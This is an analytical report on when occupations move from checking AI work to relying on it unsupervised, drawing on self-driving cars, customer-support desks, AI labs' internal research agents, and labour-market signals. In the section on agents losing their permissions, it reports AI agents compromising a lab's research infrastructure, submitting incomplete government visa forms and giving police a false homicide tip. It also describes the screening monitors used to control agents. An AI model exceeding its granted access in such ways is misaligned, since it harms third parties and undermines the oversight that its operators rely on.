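Requiring a record with no failures is also a harsh test, because a car with half the human rate of serious crashes would have only a 22% chance of covering 14 million miles without one. A fairer test uses a longer record and allows a few failures. If the test allows three failures, the 3 in the rule becomes about 7.8.

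Waymo can now meet that test for serious injuries. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel. Waymo estimates that they had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 55 fewer than human drivers would have had over that distance. With so few crashes, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.029 per million miles, which is about a seventh of the human rate. Crashes with any injury were 82% less frequent than with human drivers. Waymo's counts include crashes that other drivers caused, and about half of its cars' injury crashes were rear-end collisions.

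The comparison uses police records from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human figure for injuries to account for unreported crashes but doesn't raise the figure for serious injuries, which makes the serious-injury comparison stricter on its cars. It can't adjust for the time of day, and its cities have little snow. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Professional taxi drivers may be safer than that average, but no public data exist to check, so it is less certain that Waymo is safer than the drivers it would replace.

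Two other kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, and its results are consistent with the large reductions at intersections.

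A safety record applies only to the conditions in which it was collected. Because the main comparison excludes freeways, a regulator can't use the 271 million miles to judge performance in construction zones on Highway 101. New software also weakens the record, since an older version drove the earlier miles. A newcomer can need a long time to build a useful record. Aurora's trucks passed 100,000 driverless miles in October 2025, and even with no crashes, the rule of three would only put their crash rate below 30 per million miles.

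### Who pays when nobody checks

A doctor who signs a report or a driver at the wheel can be sued or lose a licence. Once nobody checks the system's work, responsibility has to shift, usually to the company that makes or runs the system. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the car from prosecution for how the car drives itself and makes a licensed company answerable instead. The maker of IDx-DR accepted liability for its software's errors and bought malpractice insurance, and Doctronic did the same for its AI. Waymo has partnered with the insurer Allianz for its planned services in London and Munich.

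Moving liability changes the cost of an error in the break-even rule. Suppose a doctor's review costs a clinic $30 and catches 80% of errors, and an error costs $60,000. The clinic should keep checking until the AI is 99.94% reliable. If the software company agrees to pay $54,000 of each error's cost, the clinic's own loss falls to $6,000, and it can stop checking at 99.4%. But at that rate the company would owe nearly $340 per case. To keep its cost below $5 per case, the company needs fewer than one error in about 11,000 cases, and by the rule of three, showing that takes more than 32,000 cases without an error. The shift therefore leaves the required reliability about as high as before, or higher. But it gives the decision to the party that knows the error rate best, and a company's offer to take on liability at a low price is a better sign of a coming switch than its claims about accuracy.

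A single error also has wider consequences when software is driving, because every car in the fleet runs the same software and shares its flaws. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver who did that might have lost their licence. California suspended the permits for Cruise's whole driverless fleet within weeks, the company recalled all 950 of its cars, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business. A company in that position should want its cars to be much safer than the average driver before it removes the safety driver, even where the law would let it do so sooner.

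## Customer support and software, where firms decide

A company needs no permit to let AI answer its customers or write its code, and nobody outside the firm has to approve a decision to stop checking the AI's work. A sudden switch from assistant to autonomous worker should therefore be easier to find here than in driving or medicine. Companies still pay for mistakes, however. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Air Canada had to return $880 to a customer after its chatbot made up a refund policy.

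### Klarna's first month and the two years after

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, launched an AI support assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reprints the company's results for the first month. The assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's support chats. Customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, and Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a gain of $40 million.

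| Date | Share of support requests the AI handled | Klarna's estimate of the work, in full-time agents |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Two-thirds of chats | 700 |
| May 2025 | Two-thirds of inquiries | 800 |
| November 2025 | No figure | 853 |
| Early 2026 | No figure | More than 850 |

Customer Experience Dive reported the May 2025 share and the November estimate. The estimate of 800 comes from March (2025), *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, and the latest estimate comes from *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, investor research by Sacra. The share rose from zero to two-thirds in a month and was still two-thirds fifteen months later. The AI's workload grew by 22% during 2025, but Klarna's active users grew by 32% in the year to autumn 2025, so the share may not have risen. If it stays below 90%, Klarna has no changeover time.

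Klarna's estimates of how many agents its AI's work equals are rough. The first month's figures imply about 3,300 conversations per agent. At 11 minutes each, those would take 600 hours a month, which is possible only for an agent who handles about four chats at once. In mid-2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the AI handled 1.3 million errands a month, equal to the work of about 800 people, according to OODA Loop. That is about 1,600 errands per person. Klarna may have counted conversations the first time and completed requests the second.

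### Salesforce and other support desks

In September 2025 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said he had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 (Mitchell 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). AI agents and people had each held about 1.5 million conversations with customers. Salesforce had a reason to make the results look good because it sells the same AI agents to other firms. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* quotes Benioff calling the company "customer zero" for them.

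Salesforce later reported a total of 2.6 million conversations and a resolution rate of 63%. If that rate also applied to the first 1.5 million, the AI resolved about 950,000 of them and passed the other 550,000 to staff, who would have counted them among their own. There would then have been about 2.45 million separate cases, and the AI would have closed 39% of them alone, although it handled half the conversations.

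The staffing figures need a correction too. After Benioff's remark, Salesforce told journalists that it had moved hundreds of support workers into sales, professional services and other teams. It later added that it had left other vacancies unfilled. Hundreds is far short of 4,000, and Salesforce gives no number for the rest. A former employee accused Benioff of lying and said the AI wasn't ready. ServiceNow, a rival, kept its headcount steady although its AI kept 75% of support queries from reaching staff, a larger share than Salesforce's AI handled. Staffing is therefore a poor measure of autonomous use.

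Supervised use can shrink a support desk as well. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, an adviser who wanted to issue a discount code used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes, and now types a prompt. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports the overall saving in its title. An adviser who needs 64% less time per case can handle 2.8 times as many, so L'Oréal could dismiss most of its advisers while a person still handled every one of those cases. (Shoppers at two of its brands can also track orders and get answers from the AI directly.)

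### How a case reaches a person, or doesn't

A typical support system first identifies the customer and classifies the request, say as a missing parcel. Some kinds of request, such as reports of fraud, go straight to staff. For the rest, the AI looks up the order and the refund rules and prepares an answer or an action. If its confidence is low or the refund exceeds a cap, it hands the case and a summary to a person. Otherwise it sends the reply without anyone reading it first.

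In the last stage, the firm decides how easily a customer can ask for a person and when to call a case closed, and these choices determine how good the numbers look. Many systems close a case when the customer stops writing, whether she got her refund or gave up.

Suppose 1,000 customers each have a problem, and the shop hides the button that connects them to a person. Suppose also that everyone who reaches a person gets the problem solved, and that going back to the AI with the same problem doesn't help.

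| | Button visible | Button hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI closes at first contact | 600 | 800 |
| Problems the AI really solves | 500 | 500 |
| Customers who come back with the same problem | 100 | 150 |
| Returning customers the AI turns away again | 60 | 120 |
| Share of all conversations the AI closes alone | 60% | 80% |
| Problems nobody solves | 60 | 270 |

The share of cases the AI closes alone can rise by 20 points while it solves the same number of problems as before. To avoid being misled, a firm can track each customer across chat, email and phone for a week or two and count the case as closed only if the customer doesn't come back. Some customers who don't come back may have given up, so it also helps to call a random sample and ask whether their problem was solved.

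Klarna's published figures hold up fairly well on this point, since repeat inquiries fell. Its claim that customers were as satisfied with the AI as with people is weaker, because the two got different cases. Siemiatkowski said that AI does better on basic tasks such as checking a payment, and that customers with complex problems are more satisfied with a skilled person. He also admitted that Klarna's earlier phone menus and help pages hadn't been very good, so some of the two-thirds were probably questions that another firm's website would already have answered. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant, found that it recited the help documents accurately and passed him on to a person quickly. An AI that works this way is autonomous in the strict sense, but it replaces a search of the help pages more than it replaces an expert.

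### What Klarna changed in 2025

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, that quality had suffered, and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Headlines called this a reversal, but the new staff so far were two freelancers in a trial, who could set their own hours and work anywhere in Sweden. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that he hoped such workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna used through outsourcing firms. Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, and the AI's workload kept growing afterwards.

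Klarna made it easier for customers to reach a person and tried to provide better people to help them, but it didn't put people back to checking the AI's replies. By early 2026, according to Sacra, it was turning human support into a premium service for its more valuable customers. It is unclear from Klarna's costs whether the AI paid off. Klarna credited the AI with saving $60 million, yet spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million to $50 million in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Spending per active user fell by about 10%. Klarna (2026) reports revenue of nearly $1.4 million per employee in the first quarter, four times the 2022 level. That figure presumably leaves out the outsourced agents, whose jobs the AI was most likely to take.

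The break-even rule explains how a firm can regret dropping people even when its AI hasn't got any worse. In the earlier example, reading a draft costs the shop 40 cents and a bad reply costs $8. At 97% reliability, unchecked errors cost 24 cents a reply, so the shop appears to save 16 cents by not checking. But if one badly treated customer in 50 leaves for good, and losing a customer costs $400, a bad reply really costs $16. Unchecked errors then cost 48 cents a reply, 8 cents more than checking. The loss wouldn't appear in the support budget, because the effect of customers leaving shows up months later in sales. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, made a similar criticism of Klarna, saying it had concentrated on costs and neglected the longer-term effect on customers.

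### AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies are trying the same thing with their own staff's work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the share for June 2026, but not how much of that code a person read before it took effect. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study in which human review took up the time that coding agents saved, so firms produced more code but no more finished software. Where review is the bottleneck, firms gain more from reviewing less as the agents improve.

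Two sets of figures from 2026 go further, and they measure different things.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: research and development work that Claude led | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | A separate copy of Claude |
| Anthropic: work with no human involvement | No figure | None (August) | A separate copy of Claude |
| OpenAI: delegated 2–4 hour tasks that agents finished unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | An AI classifier |
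| OpenAI: delegated 4–8 hour tasks that agents finished unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | An AI classifier |

Anthropic introduced its index in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, chat messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a six-level scale from Epoch AI. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The index weights tasks by the human time they take, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

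Between February and August, the odds that Claude led a piece of work rose at least 35-fold. At that pace, AI-led work would go from 10% to 90% in about seven and a half months, faster than any earlier changeover in this report. But the index depends on a threshold. If Claude did 45% of a typical task in February and 55% in August, that ten-point change would move most tasks into the "led" category. Other evidence suggests smoother progress. An internal experiment that The Next Web describes compared Claude's choice of the next step with the researcher's at difficult points in a project. Claude's choice was at least as good 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

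Claude may also have been too generous in rating its own work, as the Center for AI Safety's automated judge was toward newer models, although rating who did the work is easier than rating its quality. The sampled tasks date from July, so they may describe February's work less well. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check the figures. METR has already had extensive access to study a related question, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This supports the claim that the agents do useful work, but it can't confirm the 26% figure.

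OpenAI's figures suggest a much more gradual change. The odds that an agent would finish a two-to-four-hour task unaided rose 2.8-fold in seven months. At that rate, the success rate would take 29 months to rise from 10% to 90%. The same calculation gives 24 months for four-to-eight-hour tasks. METR's curve for software tasks gave 28 months. OpenAI's figures come from real requests by its researchers, so the agreement is some evidence that the curve applies beyond test questions. But the mix of tasks changed over those months. As researchers learn what agents do well, they give them more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the agents don't improve.

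The remaining supervision was heavy in some places and light in others. The classifier described in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) judges only tasks whose outcomes it can verify. In the preceding six months, a person had stepped in at least once on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. People also chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Software screened every action beforehand and blocked one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week afterward, and about 50 of those went to a person.

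Anthropic's agents therefore work in very long AI chains. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair, and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. The task is still supervised because the engineer decides whether to deploy. If the engineer always says yes, the company has little reason to keep asking, so it would be useful to publish the share of these requests that engineers reject.

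### Monitoring runs and writing serving code

The averages hide a wide gap between tasks in the same job. In OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Udinmwen (2026) puts this contrast in the headline of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

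The odds of success are 11 times higher on the monitoring than on the serving code. If the odds on both improve at the overall rate of 2.8-fold in seven months, the serving code will reach 79% about 16 months after the monitoring did. That moderate gap could widen because the serving code needs to be more reliable. Someone watching a training run can usually restart it after a false alarm, whereas a bug in the serving code reaches every user. A 79% success rate is also well below the 95% at which even the refund desk could stop checking.

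Researchers at OpenAI have already changed how they work. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and by October they were working 5.7 for each researcher. One team stopped holding office hours to help colleagues fix failed experiments because so few people came. That looks like a small switch within the occupation, in a task where a wrong answer does little harm and the researcher finds out at once whether the fix worked. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output. Researchers interviewed for the November update complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop", though one had no confidence of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

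### When agents lost their permissions

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran the training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and linked the pause to an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 7 August, early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to add further limits, and the computing power used for Astra-class experiments fell by 59% the following week. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, so total computing power across the affected workloads hardly changed.

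Anthropic took a similar step in October. In tests and internal use, Claude had submitted incomplete visa applications on a US government website and given Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The company responded by cutting its internal tests off from the live internet, according to AI Forecast Ledger. OpenAI had said in September that it would publish regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models, and began with six. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

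These reversals had a different cause from Klarna's. The agents were getting better at their tasks when they lost their permissions. In the break-even rule, both reliability (p) and the cost of an error (L) had risen, because an agent that can break into other systems can do far more damage than one that writes faulty code. If an agent's failure rate halves while its worst failures become ten times as expensive, the firm has five times as much reason to check it. The prediction in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* that AI stays the cheapest choice doesn't apply here, because the charge for risk had risen.

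The two laboratories took away internet access, added automatic monitors and confined the strongest model to more secure systems. They did not go back to having a person approve every action, because with thousands of agents that would take too many people. The limits also reduce what agents can do, so work that depends on the internet might go back to people while the number of unreviewed actions barely changes. A forecaster would need to record which tasks agents lost permission to do as well as how many actions went unreviewed.

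Reversals also limit the share of support desks that use AI autonomously. Suppose that each year 40% of the desks that still check every reply stop doing so, and 10% of those that had stopped resume checking. The share in autonomous use levels off at 80%, where equal numbers of desks switch each way. It never reaches 90%, even if every desk has tried autonomous use at some time. If only 2% resume checking each year, the share levels off at about 95%. A count of firms that have ever switched would not show the difference between these two cases.

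How easily a firm can reverse a move to autonomous AI depends on which workers it kept. Customer Experience Dive reports that Klarna had laid off support workers who knew the company well, and Mitchell relays a report that Klarna drafted staff from marketing, engineering and legal to answer the phone. Salesforce still employs hundreds of its former support engineers in other roles and could presumably ask some of them to return. OpenAI kept its researchers in their jobs throughout and could tighten the rules in a day.

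## What usage, hiring and price data show in advance

Klarna's AI went from handling none of the company's support chats to two-thirds of them within a month, so the announcement gave no advance warning. A useful early sign changes well before the switch to autonomous work and rarely changes when no switch follows. It must also be measurable for a single occupation, because an average over all office work reveals little about insurance clerks.

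False alarms matter a great deal because few occupations are likely to switch to autonomous AI in any short period. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 occupations will switch within two years, and that a sign appears beforehand in 80% of those but also in 10% of the other 950. The sign appears in 40 occupations that switch and 95 that don't, so only about 30% of its warnings are right. If a forecaster waits for two such signs to agree, and the signs are independent, about three-quarters of the warnings are right. Real signs probably aren't independent, since a burst of enthusiasm for AI can raise usage and cut hiring at the same time. Nobody knows the actual false-alarm rates, because too few occupations have completed the switch.

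### Delegation and collaboration

The best public data on usage come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that match samples of Claude conversations to the tasks in O\*NET. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated when the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. That covers direct orders, such as "translate this document", and feedback loops, in which the user asks for changes. Most other conversations count as augmentation, because the user and Claude work on the task together.

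Companies that connect their own software to Claude mostly delegate tasks to it, and Claims Journal (2025) reported that 77% of their usage followed automated patterns. In the chat product, the automated share has both risen and fallen. The January edition of the index, Anthropic (2026), put it at 45% for November 2025, down from 49% that August, so a high reading in one month may not signal a lasting shift.

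A conversation can count as automated even if a person checks everything. A user who asks Claude to make an email more casual has just read the email, and a lawyer who requests a translation with a one-line prompt may still compare every sentence with the original. Anthropic's users also differ from the workforce, since computer and mathematical jobs account for roughly 30% of Claude usage but 4% of American employment.

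The January edition of the index assessed single occupations, weighting each task by its importance to the job and by how often Claude succeeded at it. On that measure, Anthropic found Claude proficient in large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. But no occupation in O\*NET had all of its tasks done by Claude in July 2026, according to Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, in Fortune (2026).

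Delegation depends on the tool as well as the model. The June edition rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, than in its chat products. Two-thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more on the same kind of work. In a typical chat that produces a blog post, the user and Claude go back and forth 13 times, while the typical Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. The gap remains when both products use the same model. So delegation in an occupation could rise quickly when its workers get an agent that suits them, and the launch of a good agent for bookkeepers, for example, would itself be a warning.

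Asking workers what they expect is less useful. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their usage. Nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year. But people in highly exposed jobs expected about the same increase as people in less exposed ones, so their answers can't show which occupation will switch first.

### How long agents run alone

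Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came not only from better models but also from users learning to trust the tool and giving it bigger jobs.

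Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user turns this off. New users turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching for problems.

These averages can mislead when many new users arrive. In early 2026, for example, the number of users doubled in about six weeks. Suppose half of all sessions come from beginners, who approve automatically 20% of the time, and half from experienced users, who do so 40% of the time, for an average of 30%. If beginners' sessions double and experienced users' sessions stay the same, the average falls to about 27%, although nobody has become more cautious. Following the same users over time avoids this problem.

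Automatic approval removes the checks within an AI chain, but it isn't yet autonomous use because the programmer may still read the finished code. It should be an early sign of autonomous use, since people who insist on approving every step are unlikely to accept the result unread.

There is little evidence outside software. Anthropic examined 998,481 actions that agents took through its business interface. Nearly half were software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, with the share falling from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review the work later, so the true share with human review may be higher. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, looked irreversible. For a support desk, this share may be the most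 useful one to track, because emails to customers are its core output.

### Corrections and planted errors

Corrections by a firm's own reviewers should give better warning than usage data, because reviewers judge the AI's work every day. Leaving aside style edits, the share of drafts they correct equals the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch. If the share of drafts corrected at a refund desk falls from 10% to 4% in a year, the AI may be making fewer errors, or the reviewers may have become less careful.

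| | AI's error rate | Errors that reviewers catch | Drafts they correct | Bad replies that go out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 12.5% | 80% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Now, if the AI improved | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| Now, if the reviewers got careless | 12.5% | 32% | 4% | 8.5% |

The manager can check whether the AI has improved or reviewers are missing more mistakes by adding 100 drafts with known mistakes to the review queue, then removing them before they reach a customer. If reviewers catch about 80, the AI has improved, but if they catch only about 32, it hasn't. The test costs $40 at 40 cents a draft, and its margin of error is below ten points, which is small enough to distinguish the two results. Airport security uses the same method, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

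The planted mistakes have to resemble the AI's own. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of planted spelling mistakes but only half of the wrong refund amounts the AI produces. A 4% correction rate would then suggest an error rate of 4.4%, when the true rate is 8%. Reusing errors that customers have complained about avoids this problem, but it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

A manager who watches only the correction rate may well stop checking the AI's work in either case, so the rate is a fair guide to when the firm will switch. Planted errors help predict whether it will later switch back.

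This may be the best sign, but its main weakness is that firms seldom publish either number. The nearest public substitute is how often programmers later delete or undo code. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of a study of Anthropic's own staff, reports no difference on this measure between code that agents wrote and code that people wrote. That is encouraging, but the measure doesn't count mistakes that nobody has found.

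### How much one person can supervise

A reviewer who spends a minute on each AI draft can read 480 in an eight-hour day. If a company sends 3,000 AI replies a day for each reviewer, reviewers have under ten seconds per reply and must be skipping or skimming most of them, whatever the company's review policy is. An outsider can often make this estimate from a company's staff numbers and case volumes.

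The staff study *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), gives the best figures for a single firm. In March 2026, agents at Anthropic worked more hours than employees for the first time. By August, the agents that employees directed personally worked six hours for every employee hour. For non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Sixfold growth in five months means doubling about every two months. If the reading grew at the same pace, it would fill the whole week by October.

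People were already the slow part of the process at Anthropic. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the time in their sessions waiting for a person, and that the share of sessions employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. This puts pressure on a firm to check agents' work less, though *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, unlike an idle employee. Anthropic sells these agents, so the ratio at an ordinary firm is probably far lower.

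### Prices per job and insurance

Software companies have usually charged for each person who uses their product. If AI does the work alone, the customer needs fewer users, so the seller has a reason to charge for each completed job instead. In 2023, Intercom, which makes customer-service software, began charging 99 cents for each conversation its AI agent resolved. Salesforce launched its agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent solved the problem.

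Only pricing like Intercom's, which charges per resolved conversation, provides much evidence about reliability. If each attempt cost the seller 30 cents, the seller would lose money unless the AI resolved at least 30% of conversations. But the seller doesn't pay for the damage when the AI gives a wrong answer that the customer believes. Intercom also counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, so its count has the same flaw as closure rates at support desks. Pricing per job is therefore evidence that AI closes cases, but weak evidence that it closes them correctly.

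Insurance prices are more informative because the insurer pays for the errors. In the earlier example, wrongly closing a customer's account costs the shop $400 and a check costs 40 cents. If an insurer offers to cover the full loss for 30 cents per closure, it must expect fewer than one error in 1,333 closures, and the shop can save money by buying the policy and dropping the check. If the insurer charges $2, the shop should keep checking.

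In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to sell cover for losses that AI chatbots cause, but from January 2026 new standard wording let American insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. An insurer might refuse cover even if errors were rare, because one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of firms in the same week. Insurers also need a record of past losses to set a price, so cheap cover is more likely to arrive around the time an occupation switches to autonomous AI than years ahead.

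### Freelance work

Freelance markets should react sooner than payrolls because clients can stop hiring freelancers without dismissing anyone, but the data are much weaker than this argument. *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) surveyed 52 online freelancers in Nairobi who did writing, transcription, virtual assistance and programming, and interviewed 20 of them. Participants described more competition and changes in how they did their tasks, but the sample is too small to establish how far prices or volumes have moved.

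Average prices can rise as AI takes over work. Suppose clients buy 80 simple translations at $50 and 20 difficult ones at $300, an average of $100. If AI takes over 60 of the simple ones, the average price of the remaining jobs rises to $175, while total spending falls from $10,000 to $7,000. The number of jobs and the price of one fixed kind of job are safer measures to track.

Freelancers also change fields. Latif cites research by Jing Liu and colleagues, who found that many freelance writers began bidding for programming work after ChatGPT appeared. Their arrival could push down programming rates before AI replaced any freelance programmers.

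### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records give the best labour data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records up to June 2026 from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

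The 13%, 16% and 19% figures that people often quote as one rising series do not all use the same measure. The study's first version, in August 2025, reported 13%, and the revision three months later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), reported 16%, both adjusted for changes at each firm. The current 19% comes from a simpler measure. By that measure the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points in eleven months.

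The main dispute is over how much of this gap AI has caused. The table shows how the estimate for workers aged 22 to 25 changes as Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for other differences between occupations. Each estimate compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms in the data since 2018.

| What the estimate allows for | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points | Margin of error (95%) |
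|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | ± 7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ± 8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | ± 9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | ± 10 |
| All of these together | 8.0 | ± 11 |

Some critics blamed rising interest rates, which slowed tech industry hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered them in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), and the second row supports their answer. Education is a more serious problem, because allowing for it halves the gap and makes it statistically uncertain. But exposed jobs mostly need degrees, so AI itself could be why graduates' jobs are doing worse, and allowing for education might then remove a real effect. Employment in more and less exposed occupations also moved differently during the pandemic, before generative AI was in wide use. With the broadest set of controls, the declines become significant only in 2024,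 according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, so other causes probably explain the earlier ones.

Using government survey data, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared either with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Employment in exposed occupations could still have fallen, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and takes a shop job instead lowers employment in programming without adding to unemployment. Similarly, after telephone exchanges were automated, the young women who would have become operators found other work.

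The link between these declines and autonomous use is at most suggestive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the declines concentrated in occupations where people use Claude in an automated way, with no similar pattern where use is mostly collaborative. But the automated category includes feedback loops in which a person reads every draft, and the time savings at L'Oréal suggest that supervised use can also reduce hiring. A fall in junior hiring is therefore good evidence that something in an occupation has changed, but much weaker evidence that people are about to stop checking the AI's work.

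A forecaster studying one occupation can use the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly tracker, which covers more than 730 occupations. By July 2026, employment of the youngest software developers and customer service representatives had fallen substantially, while employment of older workers in both occupations had grown. The tracker includes only firms with five years of records, so it leaves out a young company that runs support almost entirely on AI. If change comes through new firms replacing old ones, the tracker will understate it.

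### Why employment moves late

Firms find it easier to leave a post empty than to dismiss someone. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. Suppose a support desk employs 100 people, and each year 30% leave and are replaced. If AI lets the desk manage with 90, it hires 20 people that year instead of 30, so hiring falls by a third and headcount by a tenth. If the desk could manage with 40 people but won't dismiss anyone, it will take more than two and a half years to shrink to that size, even if it hires nobody.

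Growth in demand can hide the change entirely, as it did for telephone operators, whose numbers kept rising until their town converted to automatic switching. Anthropic tripled its staff in a year, yet the junior share of its technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports that about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers had hired fewer people because of AI.

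Job advertisements move before headcount for the same reason, as they did for bank tellers. But they also drop in slowdowns unrelated to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Wiles and Horton suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling. Comparing advertisements in exposed occupations with those in similar unexposed ones accounts for slowdowns, and comparing actual hires instead also avoids counting jobs that employers don't fill.

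### The likely order

The order below is based mostly on how firms make decisions, because nobody has yet followed an occupation through the whole sequence. Some signs will overlap, and junior hiring can fall long before anyone stops checking the AI's work. Where the law requires a permit, firms apply for it before most of the market signs appear.

| Sign | When it should move | Latest public figure | How well supported |
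|---|---|---|---|
| AI's reliability on the occupation's own tasks, including 80% and 99% time horizons | Years before the switch | Horizons for software doubling about every 3.6 months | Good for software at 50% and 80%, poor elsewhere and at 99% |
| Delegation and automatic approval | A year or more before | Automatic approval in over 40% of experienced Claude Code users' sessions | Fair for software, weak for other work |
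| Reviewers' correction rate, with planted errors | Months to years before | None by occupation | Strong reasoning, very little public data |
| Outputs supervised per person | Months before | Six agent hours per employee hour at Anthropic | Fair, but from one unusual firm |
| Cheap insurance, or a seller accepting liability | Around the switch | No public prices by occupation | Fair in driving and medicine, weak elsewhere |
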